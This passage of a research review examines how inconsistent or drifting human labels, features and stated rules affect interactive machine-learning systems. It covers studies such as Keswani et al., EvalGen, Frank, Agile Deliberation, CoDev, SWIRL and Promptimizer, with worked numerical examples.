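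*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more people and eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, it analysed 404 who had completed three to five valid sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the features were evenly divided, so clashing reasons within a case seem to be one source of conflicting labels over time.

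These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would depart from their more frequent answer only about 34 percent of the time on average, so a rate of 20 percent is more than halfway from perfect consistency to random answering.

### Telling a new concept from noise

A person who changes an answer may have revised their policy, or may have kept the same policy and found the case too close to call. To look for revised policies, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each person's answers from each session. They compared the predictions of each person's models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions matched less often when the sessions were further apart, as expected if policies drift, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

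They also split the participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their answers were and by how stable their models were.

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models probably hadn't adopted a new concept. They tended to weigh many features at once, which would leave many pairs nearly balanced.

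The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that the weight these participants gave to different features shifted substantially over the sessions. But the measure of this shift adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall. A regression fitted to 60 erratic answers will also produce different weights each time, even if the person's policy hasn't changed. Keswani and colleagues accept that these people may just have answered more randomly.

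Even the most stable participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or getting tired and taking shortcuts. A model should follow the change in the first case and perhaps ignore it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

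### Criteria that change during the work

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named changes in what a person means by a category while labelling "concept evolution". They warn that it can make labels inconsistent and so harm learning. Expertise does not prevent it. When nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, they gave the same label an average of 81.7 percent of the time. For six of them, the changes went significantly more in one direction than the other, as when more pages move into a category than out of it. Random slips should go both ways about equally often, so the imbalance suggests that the concept changed.

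Stated criteria can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for checking the output of large language models. The user approves or writes criteria and grades some outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then generates several automatic checks for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the grades, so it combines general rules with labelled examples. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to produce checks for a language model's lists of the well-known people and things mentioned in each of 100 tweets.

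Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people, for example, first required every item in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most items were. A list with one ordinary noun would have counted as bad early in the session and good later, although the person's wording of the criterion might not have changed.

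Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They describe it as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. The two people who started by grading still kept refining their criteria afterwards. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Labels can therefore look more consistent than the concept behind them, and a model trained on them would have no evidence that the concept had changed.

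A study of nine people working on one task can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues don't report how many grades changed or whether the later criteria were better. They doubted that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw.

That dependence can also be a reason to distrust the newer criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which studied both domain experts and lay users, asks whether criteria drift is a real change of mind or a reaction to the outputs on the screen. After people started reviewing outputs, some themes became less common in their criteria, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. A hiring panel could start to insist on teaching experience after seeing three poor lecturers in a row, and forget a requirement that all three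 had met.

### When people choose different features

Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, measured how much people differ when they choose features for the same case. They showed 30 people from Prolific 30 photographs of birds each. For each photograph, participants ticked whichever of 28 concepts, such as wing colour and bill length, seemed relevant to identifying the species. When several people judged the same photograph, their selections differed by an average of 9.6 concepts.

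Barker and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they counted the difference of 9.6, but they do show three people's selections for each of three photographs. In these examples, counting every concept that only one of two people ticked gives an average difference of 8, while comparing just the number of ticks gives about 3. The 9.6 therefore probably means that two people typically disagreed about whether to include roughly a third of the 28 concepts. For one bird, the three participants ticked five, nine and six concepts, and size was the only one they all ticked.

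Individual users also ticked different numbers of concepts from one photograph to the next. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because a bird with a striking head may call for different evidence from one with a striking tail.

Barker and colleagues then gave the selected concepts to a classifier that can work with any subset of the 28. It was less accurate with people's selections than with random selections of the same size. It reached its best accuracy, 76.1 percent, with only six concepts per photograph when an algorithm chose them. People favoured general features such as shape and rarely ticked specialised ones such as the colour of the nape. They weren't necessarily bird experts, and some said they did not understand all the terms. The result suggests that treating a lay person's selection as a hard constraint can hurt a model, as the newsgroup words lowered some models' scores,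 though this may not apply to experts' selections.

Two other studies asked people for features that would help predict something about themselves. In the first, *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, Li, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) described an AI system that predicts a job candidate's salary from age, education, experience and sector, and asked people what else it should consider in their own case. They recruited 107 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk but kept the answers of only 41, mostly because many of the others said they had used generative AI to complete the survey. The suggestions were diverse enough for an algorithm to sort them into 61 clusters. Many resembled columns in existing salary datasets, but others, such as communication skills and industry certifications, did not.

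The second study kept 58 of 100 participants. Each chose and ranked the five questions they thought would best help a model predict their general health, from a list of 22 yes-or-no questions about diet, exercise, teeth and similar topics. Li and colleagues compared these choices with those of an algorithm that picks questions for each person according to how uncertain the model is. The algorithm nearly always started with the same question and mostly used eight or nine of the 22 across all participants. The participants' own choices varied more, though most concerned alcohol, nutrition and exercise.

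Participants felt confident in their own rankings, yet most said they would prefer a computer's. The paper's text gives no percentages for either answer. The question may also have measured people's general opinion of computers, because the survey, as Li and colleagues describe it, did not show participants a computer's ranking to compare with their own. The researchers also could not tell whose features led to better predictions, because the results varied too much. Still, the answers suggest that people can be confident in a reason without wanting a model to be bound by it.

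The variation in these two studies differs from the variation over birds, where Barker's participants disagreed about which features mattered in the same photograph. Li's participants each judged their own case. If one person's salary depends on a certificate and another's on language skills, both can be right, just as the panel can appoint two people for different reasons.

People can also disagree while using the same words. Two of the practitioners who tested EvalGen had a criterion against hashtags in the output. Given a tweet with the hashtag "#Nike", one wanted the system to leave Nike out, while the other wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the symbol, which matched only the second person's grades. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) describes a similar problem among online workers who label data. Incomplete guidelines lead workers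 to interpret a category differently, and screening out those who seem careless doesn't solve this.

### What unstable answers do to accuracy

Keswani and colleagues also measured how well models could predict the choices of stable and unstable people. For each participant, they trained a neural network on 80 percent of the answers and tested it on the rest. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A single language model trained on answers from all participants had a higher error rate than these networks in every group, and the gap between the stable and unstable groups was only 5 points.

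Part of the 16-point gap would exist even if the networks had learned each person's policy perfectly, because the test answers were inconsistent too. If someone gives their usual answer to a difficult pair only 80 percent of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong on that pair 20 percent of the time. The study doesn't separate this unavoidable error from the error caused by training on inconsistent answers.

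Another test provides some evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues trained networks on one session and tested them on all the later ones. For the 153 doubly unstable people, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. A constant rate of slips would not explain this increase, since it would produce as many errors soon after training as later. Shifting policies could explain it, but so could growing carelessness.

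The participants in this study supplied choices without reasons, so the study can't show how contradictory local rules affect a learner. None of the other studies discussed here varied only the number of such contradictions. Možina and colleagues came closest in their experiment with welfare claims, but they replaced labels at random and kept both the labels and the reasons for the seven explained claims correct. Testing the effect of contradictory reasons would require keeping the labels correct and controlling the share of reasons that conflict. Dix and colleagues leave the handling of conflicting explanations to future research.

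## What can be done when users' features or rules conflict?

When labels or reasons conflict, a learning system can question the user, help them work out what they mean, or keep different people's answers separate. The right response depends on why the conflict arose, which the labels often don't show. *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift* (2021) examines this problem for classifiers whose categories form a hierarchy, such as "spaniel" within "dog". If someone starts giving every picture in one category a second label, they may have decided that the first category belongs inside the second, or they may have changed what they mean by each. According to the paper, such changes are hard to tell apart, and a system that confuses them will make systematic errors.

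### Asking the user to check a suspected slip

Skeptical learning treats a surprising label as a possible mistake. The system compares each new label with what it has learned from earlier ones, and questions the user when they seem to conflict. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2024), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, built this into Frank, a tool that helps a person label a table of records. In outline, it works as follows:

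1. The user labels a record.
2. Frank predicts the label with a readable model trained on the records the user has already labelled.
3. If the prediction differs from the user's label and Frank's measure of skepticism is high enough, it challenges the user.
4. The user changes the label or overrules the challenge.
5. Frank adjusts its model to take in the final label, and the user moves on to the next record.

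As Dix and colleagues describe it, the challenge points to a very similar record that the user put in a different class. The user may then correct the new label or realise that the earlier one was wrong.

Mazzoni and colleagues tested Frank on three datasets with simulated users. They report that Frank's interventions improved the accuracy and fairness of the decisions. However, a simulated expert who knew every correct answer became less accurate by accepting every challenge.

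Suppose there are two classes, a user labels 95 percent of records correctly, a model labels 80 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 23 of every 100 records. The user will be right on 19 of those and the model on 4, so a user who always deferred to the model would fall from 95 to 80 percent accuracy.

Now suppose the model is 99 percent accurate on half of the records, and the system can identify that half and challenges the user only there. About five in six challenges would point to real mistakes, and a user who always accepted the model's answer when challenged would rise to 97 percent accuracy. For a perfect expert, every challenge would still be a false alarm. A useful system therefore needs good estimates of both its own reliability and the user's.

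The model's confidence is unreliable when the user's concept has changed. Suppose a selection panel accepts 50 well-published candidates and then starts to require teaching experience. A model trained on those 50 decisions will predict with high confidence that the next well-published candidate should be accepted, and it will flag the panel's first rejections under the new policy. If the panel reverses those rejections, its labels will follow a policy it no longer holds, much like the grades of the EvalGen user who wanted new grades to match earlier ones.

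### Answering a challenge with a difference

Frank's user can overrule a challenge. Dix and colleagues propose also letting the user answer it with a comparative reason, as described in the first section, but have not built or tested this exchange. If the panel rejects candidate X, the exchange could go as follows.

| Candidate | Publications | Years of teaching | Grants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
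| X | 30 | 1 | 20,000 | reject |
| Y | 31 | 6 | 20,000 | accept |
| Z | 30 | 1 | 400,000 | accept |

The system asks the panel to confirm its decision on candidate X, and the panel does. The system then shows candidate Y, who is very similar to X but was accepted. The panel answers that Y has much more teaching experience. The system next shows Z, who was accepted despite having taught as little as X, and the panel answers that Z's grants are much larger. When the system learns again, it has to include the decision on X and base it on both teaching and grants. It still has to estimate how much grant income makes up for a lack of teaching.

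The counterexamples in argument-based learning test whether an expert's reason is too broad, whereas this exchange starts by testing the label. If the label was a mistake, a user who would rather defend it than withdraw it can usually find a reason, because two candidates nearly always differ in something. The learner would then have to use an invented rule to explain a wrong label, which could do more damage than the label alone.

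The exchange could also persuade users to abandon correct labels. Dix and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot that offered evidence against conspiracy theories reduced people's belief in them, which suggests that a system acting as a critic can change minds. They also warn that dialogue may make such systems more persuasive, and that the form of a response can be more compelling than its content. A changed label therefore doesn't prove that the original was a mistake. A designer could estimate how much being challenged sways users by occasionally challenging labels that the system has no reason to doubt and counting how many users change them.

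### Organising a concept that is still forming

A challenge doesn't help much if the user hasn't yet decided what they want. Structured labelling, which Kulesza and colleagues introduced in 2014, lets people put off such decisions and revise them later. Amershi, one of its developers, explains it in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016) with the task of labelling items as "cat" or "not cat". An ordinary tool offers only those two categories, while structured labelling also lets the user create named groups inside each one, such as "lions" or "cat posters".

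If the user later decides that lions count as cats, they can move the whole group of lions at once. With ordinary labels, they would have to find every lion they had already labelled. Users can also merge and split groups. An assisted version recommends a group for each new item to help people treat similar items alike.

In a controlled comparison of the three versions, people revised their labels more and labelled more consistently when they could group items. These differences were statistically significant. People also preferred structured labelling to ordinary labelling. Amershi's summary does not give the number of participants, state the size of the improvement in words, or report whether the labels produced more accurate models. Labels could be consistent and still misrepresent what the person wants, although the extra revisions suggest that people were reconsidering their decisions.

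Grouping saves work only if the new concept follows the boundaries of the existing groups. For example, a panel that grouped applicants by publications and then began to care about teaching would have to reread every group. The assisted version could also discourage people from changing their minds, because its recommendations presumably follow the groups they have already made.

The groups contain more information than the final labels. A tag such as "lions" is close to a local reason because it names what similar cases have in common. Amershi suggests that a learner could use the groups, for instance, to find features specific to one group or to measure accuracy within each group.

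### Searching for borderline cases

In structured labelling, users come across the cases that need most thought only by chance. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, present a system that looks for those cases while helping a person define a subjective visual category such as "healthy food". A vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input, then follows the definition to classify pictures. Wang and colleagues based the process on interviews with five professional content moderators and on 20 definitions written by moderators.

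In the first stage, the system breaks a compound concept into at most three parts and suggests kinds of image that might belong inside or outside each part, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food. The user looks at examples and includes, excludes or discards each kind. A language model then suggests searches for doubtful cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressings. The system retrieves 50 to 100 images for each search and groups similar ones. The second stage repeats these steps:

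1. The system chooses a group of images.
2. From that group, it picks a small batch that raises a single question, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish may contain.
3. The user labels the batch and can explain any disagreement with the classifier.
4. A language model writes several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one with the highest F1 score on all the images the user has labelled so far. The user can edit it.

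The system chooses groups that have been useful before, but also tries ones it has seldom shown. It gives each group this score:

average usefulness + β √(ln t / n)

Here *t* is the number of the round, *n* is how many times the user has seen the group, and β sets how strongly the system favours unfamiliar groups. One possible measure of usefulness is the share of the classifier's errors that the user's answers corrected. If β is 0.2, then in round 10 a group shown four times with an average usefulness of 0.4 scores 0.55, while a group shown once with a usefulness of 0.3 scores 0.60, so the system would choose the second group.

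This design is better suited to users who make their definition more precise than to users who reverse a decision, because the procedure adds new labels without removing old ones. If a user accepts a salad with creamy dressing in round 1 and rejects a similar one in round 4, both labels count towards the F1 score. A revised definition can match both labels only if it distinguishes between the two salads.

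### What nine people achieved with it

Wang and colleagues recruited nine people from their organisation with no professional experience of content moderation. Each took part in two 90-minute sessions on different concepts. They used Agile Deliberation in one session and manual deliberation in the other, where they searched for borderline images and edited the definition themselves. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Participants spent about 45 minutes on a definition and then labelled 200 new images to test their own classifier.

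The researchers also tested two automatic methods against each person's labels. The zero-shot classifier used only the short initial description of the concept. Modeling Collaborator, an earlier system, expanded that description without user feedback. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Concept and participants' method | Zero-shot | Modeling Collaborator | Participants' definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
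| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Participants who used Agile Deliberation improved on the zero-shot classifier's F1 score by 0.11 and 0.10 on the two concepts. Manual deliberation raised the score by 0.08 for one concept and lowered it by 0.03 for the other. Each average comes from only four or five people if the concepts were divided evenly, and Wang and colleagues report no significance test for the F1 scores. Precision increased but recall fell. For "paid to play", recall dropped from 0.80 to 0.63 with Agile Deliberation, so the final classifiers missed over a third of the images their users wanted to catch.

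The healthy food results are particularly hard to compare. The zero-shot classifier already agreed much better with the manual group, which left less room for improvement. The two groups also seem to have meant different things by "healthy". Precision divided by recall gives the number of images a person accepted relative to the number the classifier selected, and this ratio is about 0.33 for the Agile Deliberation group and 0.79 for the manual group. If the zero-shot classifier selected much the same images for everyone, the manual group judged more than twice as many images healthy as the Agile Deliberation group did.

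With so few people, this could be chance. But participants labelled the test images after their session, so seeing the borderline cases may also have made the Agile Deliberation group stricter. If so, the system changed the standard it was later scored against. Users had also spent 45 minutes seeing the classifier's answers and explanations. Some of the rise in F1 could come from people adopting distinctions the classifier could apply, and the study cannot separate this effect from the classifier learning the users' own distinctions.

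Wang and colleagues also gave the finished definitions to two other vision-language models. The table shows how much each model's F1 changed from its zero-shot score.

| Model | Paid to play, Agile | Paid to play, manual | Healthy food, Agile | Healthy food, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (used in the sessions) | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
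| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Definitions from both methods mostly remained useful on the two new models, but for "paid to play" the manual definitions gained more on both. Some of Agile Deliberation's advantage may therefore come from fitting the wording to one model.

There is clearer evidence that participants found Agile Deliberation easier. They rated the effort needed for good performance at 3.11 with Agile Deliberation and 4.67 with manual deliberation, and their stress or annoyance at 1.67 and 3.00. Both differences were significant, and all nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation. They rated how well they had expressed their ideas only slightly higher with Agile Deliberation, at 5.56 compared with 5.11.

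### Separating people and their reasons

Helping people clarify their concepts won't remove a conflict between people who want different things. The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each person, which worked better than one shared language model in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. But separate models need more labels. If three people label 100 cases each, each model learns from 100 examples instead of 300, even where all three agree.

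Grouping cases by their importance values, the untested suggestion by Dix and colleagues mentioned earlier, could let people who reason alike share a model. Suppose doctors explain four diagnoses with these values.

| Case | Fever | White blood cell count | Patient's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A clustering algorithm would put cases 1 and 2 in one group and cases 3 and 4 in another.

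A new patient has no importance values, so the system has to choose a group some other way. If the groups reflect different kinds of patient, the system could learn to identify a patient's group from the medical records. But if they reflect two doctors who would weigh the same patient's symptoms differently, nothing in the record will show which group is right.

Dix and colleagues also suggest giving experts more weight, which requires choosing how much more. Suppose one expert is right 90 percent of the time, several novices are right 70 percent of the time, and everyone makes mistakes independently. For a choice between two equally likely answers, the best weight for each person is the logarithm of their odds of being right. This is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for the expert and ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for each novice. The expert should outvote two novices, whose weights add up to 1.69, but not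 three, whose weights add up to 2.54.

This calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that people differ only in how often they find it. That makes sense for a diagnosis that a later test can confirm. But if one member of the panel values research and another values teaching, a larger weight only gives one member's preference more power. Estimating expertise from how often someone agrees with the majority would make this worse, because anyone with an unusual concept would look unreliable. Chang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in crowdsourcing, where attempts to detect poor work can cause honest contributions to be rejected.

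### Combining local models in a shared one

Sometimes people only seem to disagree, because each has taught the model about different cases and it has generalised too far. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, address this with CoDev, a system for text. They define a "concept" as a limited range of texts together with their correct labels. For example, one concept is that mentioning a religion doesn't make a sentence positive or negative.

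CoDev trains a local model for each concept, using only that user's examples, and a global model that learns from the original training data and everyone's examples. The local model covers a narrow range of texts, so it can be simple and needs little data. A user teaches a new concept as follows:

1. The user supplies a few labelled sentences, and the system trains a local model on them.
2. GPT-3, a language model, writes similar sentences, and the system favours those on which the local and global models disagree.
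3. The user rejects any sentence outside the concept and labels the others.
4. The system updates both models and repeats the process until it no longer finds disagreements.

Each label corrects whichever model was wrong. In a pilot study, one user judged that the global model was wrong to call "Alice practices Islam daily" negative and that the local model was wrong to call "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral. The two models can also make the same mistake, so the system sometimes shows sentences they agree on.

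After someone adds a concept, CoDev compares the updated global model with the local models for all earlier concepts. Users provide more labels only where new disagreements appear. Khani and Ribeiro compare this to regression testing, in which programmers check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

The selection panel can illustrate their numerical example. The model scores each candidate by adding weights for publications, grants and teaching. Among the weights that fit the data, it chooses those with the smallest sum of squares. One panel member judges a group of candidates who each have either both publications and grants or neither. She gives a score of 2 to a candidate with both but no teaching. In the original data, a candidate with grants and teaching but no publications also scored 2.

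| What the model learns from | Publications | Grants | Teaching | Score for teaching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The member's case (local model) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cases (global model) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both cases and the member's new answer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The local and global models make different predictions for a candidate who has only teaching experience, so the system asks the member about such a candidate. She answers 0, which produces the last row. The global model now gives the same answers as she does for all the candidates in her group and still fits the original data.

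The method in this example stops working if another member insists that teaching alone deserves a 2, because the weight on teaching would have to be both 0 and 2. Khani and Ribeiro assume that every text has one correct label. They acknowledge that CoDev can reveal real disagreements but has no definitive way to resolve them.

### How well CoDev avoids interference

Khani and Ribeiro compared CoDev with AdaTest, an earlier tool that also uses GPT-3 to find a model's mistakes. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They chose pairs of concepts that might interfere with each other, trained models with and without the second concept, and checked 50 sentences on which the two models disagreed.

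| Pair of concepts | Tool | Answers the new concept broke | Answers it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | CoDev | 7 | 5 |
| Conflicting | AdaTest | 24 | 2 |
| Similar | CoDev | 9 | 20 |
| Similar | AdaTest | 18 | 18 |

CoDev's data caused less damage in both tests. The tests don't measure how often interference occurs in ordinary text, because every sentence came from the region where the models disagreed. CoDev also added to the data AdaTest had generated, so the extra labels may explain some of its advantage.

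Another test started CoDev with ten biased examples. The concept covered product reviews that mentioned "battery life" or "my skin", but all the battery reviews in the examples were positive and all the skin reviews were negative. After a highly accurate classifier took the user's place and labelled 50 more reviews, CoDev's accuracy on the whole concept rose from 82.6 to 94.5 percent. Adding 50 random reviews with the same bias instead lowered it to 80.7 percent, because the model learned to rely on which product was reviewed.

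The system's advantage was small when it had to choose reviews from an existing collection instead of generating them. It averaged 88.2 percent accuracy when learning four product categories together, compared with 87.9 percent when it chose the cases it was least certain about and 87.6 percent when it chose at random.

The four users in the pilot study, three of whom knew nothing about AI, reported that the model matched their concepts better after five to seven rounds. All four reached a point where the remaining disagreements concerned sentences they could not decide how to label. The two models may then stop improving because the user has no settled answer to give them.

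### Deciding whose concept applies

Personal models work well for tasks such as sorting email, where each user can have a different result. A selection panel has to give each candidate one answer, so even with a perfect model of every member, it has to choose how to combine the models. For example, three members might agree to accept only people with enough publications and enough teaching, but judge the same candidate differently.

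| Member | Enough publications? | Enough teaching? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | accept |
| B | yes | no | reject |
| C | no | yes | reject |
| Majority | yes | yes | reject |

A system that combines the members' decisions rejects the candidate by two votes to one, but one that combines their reasons accepts the candidate, because a majority judges each requirement to be met. More labels or more accurate personal models would not settle which method to use.

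Anyone who can add a concept also has power over other users. Khani and Ribeiro note that a malicious user could teach CoDev harmful behaviour, and that they have no safeguard against this. Requiring someone else to approve each concept would reduce the risk, but it would also let the approver exclude concepts held by a minority.

Dix and colleagues raise the same question about institutions. A hospital's staff differ, but they share a purpose shaped by their organisation and the community it serves. Explanations that may suit their hospital could be misleading at another, so anyone who reuses the model needs to know which advice was local and who gave it. If a technology company owns the process, the staff who supplied the explanations may have little say over who benefits from them.

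## How do stated rules compare with labelled examples and written instructions?

A person can convey a concept by labelling cases, by stating rules, or by describing it in words to a language model, which can then sort cases without further training. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, had the same people try all three. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, and asked them to imagine that their videos about gun control had attracted a flood of comments. The comments were real ones from a political channel on YouTube. Each participant first marked 100 of them "keep" or "remove" as a personal test set, then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each of three tools, in random order:

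- With the labelling tool, people marked more comments, and the system chose those it was least certain about. A naive Bayes classifier learned from the answers.
- With the rule tool, people listed phrases. A rule removed any comment that contained a phrase from one list, or from each of two lists, unless it also contained a phrase from a list of exceptions. A language model suggested similar phrases.
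- With the instruction tool, people described a kind of unwanted comment and could add examples. A 2023 version of GPT-4 decided which comments fitted the description.

The table shows the average differences between the finished filters. Asterisks mark statistically significant ones.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |
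| Instructions minus labels | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Instructions minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |

Instructions caught many more of the comments that participants wanted to remove, but accuracy hardly changed. On average, 35 of a participant's 100 test comments were unwanted, so an increase of 0.23 in recall means catching about eight more of them. For accuracy to stay the same, the instructions must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. F1 still rises because its formula leaves out comments correctly kept. Participants disagreed about whether this was an improvement. One worried about living in an echo chamber and preferred to let some unpleasant comments through, while another didn't mind losing harmless comments because there were always plenty more.

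Instructions also worked faster, reaching 95 percent of their best average F1 within five minutes. At that point they led rules by 0.155, but the lead shrank to 0.105 by the end as people added phrases to their rules. People read an average of 53 comments while writing instructions, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels, which matters if the comments are abusive.

Each method had the same 15 minutes, a control that the experiments on feature labels lacked. But each method also used a different algorithm, so a stronger classifier might have learned more from the same labels. Wang and colleagues also set up GPT-4 to reply quickly, which reduced quality somewhat. No one seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with a language model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the lead is known only for GPT-4.

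### Why each filter was hard to correct

Participants found labelling the least demanding method. It suited people who could recognise unwanted comments but could not define what made them unwanted. When the filter made a mistake, however, participants could not tell which label had caused it. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label. Another worried that if the labelled comments happened to mention Texas, the filter would learn to remove comments about Texas. The employee table had the same problem, because its labels fitted both salary and department.

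The rule tool highlighted the phrase that triggered each removal, so people could easily see what had gone wrong. They could add a missing synonym or spelling, but they could not describe context. One participant's rule removed comments that contained both the name of a political party and a word such as "kill", "dead" or "violence". It would remove "Democrats and Republicans both condemned the violence" and keep a threat that named no party. Another participant combined a list of insults with a list of organisations to catch attacks on organisations. The rule could check that a comment contained both, but not that the insult was aimed at the organisation. Rules worked best for narrow topics, such as hiding every mention of a particular bombing.

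Instructions were easiest for people with clear, general preferences, because GPT-4 could recognise hate speech without a list of hateful words. But it often applied the instructions too broadly. One person could not get it to distinguish mild insults such as "fool" from serious attacks, and another had the same problem with threats and other uses of "shoot" or "kill". Some errors were baffling, such as when one filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best" and another kept a comment that the filter's author had pasted into the instruction as an example of what to remove.

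Many participants made their written instructions more like rules or labelled examples. Some listed forbidden words and hoped that GPT-4 would add only spelling variants. Others pasted in misclassified comments, which amounts to labelling. Even so, precision stopped improving after the first few minutes. The rule and instruction tools both removed a comment if it matched any one rule or instruction, so adding a category could only increase removals. Participants mostly added categories because narrowing an existing one took more thought. When they ranked the tools for real-life use, no tool was significantly more popular than another.

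### Judging a rule instead of a single case

The participants had to think up their own rules. *SWIRL* (Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim, 2025) describes a system that proposes rules for the user to judge. It is for programmers who use bug-finding tools, which produce many warnings that aren't worth acting on. The programmer marks some warnings as interesting or uninteresting, and SWIRL looks for rules that cover as many uninteresting ones as possible without covering any marked interesting. A rule might cover all warnings in one part of the program that involve a call to `getProperty`. The programmer can highlight a piece of code as a reason, and SWIRL can then use it as a condition in new rules. The programmer can also give one label to everything a rule covers.

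Yetiştiren and colleagues simulated users to measure how quickly SWIRL's rules came to match the users' labels. They count a rule as aligned if at least 80 percent of the warnings it covers have the label the user would give them, and they define alignment as the share of rules that pass this test. Over 20 runs, alignment first reached 80 percent after an average of 11.8 interactions when the simulated user judged whole rules, and after 17.8 when it judged single warnings. They explain the figures this way in the results section, but in the abstract they give them as the number of interactions needed to align every rule, and in the introduction they link 12 interactions to 80 percent alignment and 18 to 100 percent.

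This measure ignores every warning that no rule covers. A single rule that was right about four of its five warnings would give an alignment of 100 percent, even if 50 other warnings had no rule. Counting interactions also favours whole rules. A verdict on a rule that covers ten warnings counts the same as a verdict on one warning, even though a careful person would read several of the ten before judging the rule.

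A study with 14 programmers suggests that this reading takes time. They got through over 20 percent more warnings with a plain list than with SWIRL. With SWIRL they felt more confident (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.6), reported slightly less mental effort, and wrote fuller descriptions of what the uninteresting warnings had in common. The study did not measure whether they judged the warnings more accurately. Together they produced 55 different rules, and everyone had at least one that nobody else did, so a fixed set of rules would not have suited them all. Yetiştiren and colleagues warn that inconsistent labels can lead to worse rules.

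### Turning a reason in plain words into a rule

Highlighting code works only when the reason is visible in the code. Dix and colleagues also wanted people to give their reasons in free text. For example, a teacher might prefer one explanation of a scientific idea because its vocabulary suits her pupils. They recognised that such a reason might contain new terms or even rules, and that even identifying these in the text would be difficult. Newer systems use a language model to identify them.

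Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, built one for filtering comments. Each filter consists of a general description, a list of things to catch, a list of things not to catch, and four examples. A user corrects it as follows:

1. The user picks a comment that the filter got wrong.
2. A language model drafts an explanation of the mistake, and the user edits it.
3. The system proposes changes, each of which may only add or reword an item on one of the two lists.
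4. It tests the changes on comments the user has already labelled and offers the best ones for approval.

Suppose a filter for hate speech catches "This party has lost its mind", and the user explains that mocking a party is not hatred of a group of people. The system might add "insults aimed at political parties" to the list of things not to catch. As in Agile Deliberation, the language model does the rewriting, but here the user can see which line came from which reason. The new line applies to every comment, though the user was explaining only one. The filter could then let through a comment that insults a party to attack the immigrants who support it, and the user would discover this in the last step's test only if they had labelled such a comment.

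Sixteen students tried three rounds of corrections and then checked their filters on 100 comments each. Recall rose from 0.51 to 0.60, while precision stayed at about 0.71. The published table lists a rise in F1 from 0.71 to 0.76, but given the average precision and recall, the average F1 could not have started above 0.59. The figures are consistent if the accuracy and F1 columns were swapped, in which case F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.64. An automatic method that revised the same starting filters without the users' reasons did about equally well. All 16 participants still preferred giving reasons, and they found the resulting changes easier to understand. The reasons therefore gave people more control over their filters but no measurable gain in accuracy.

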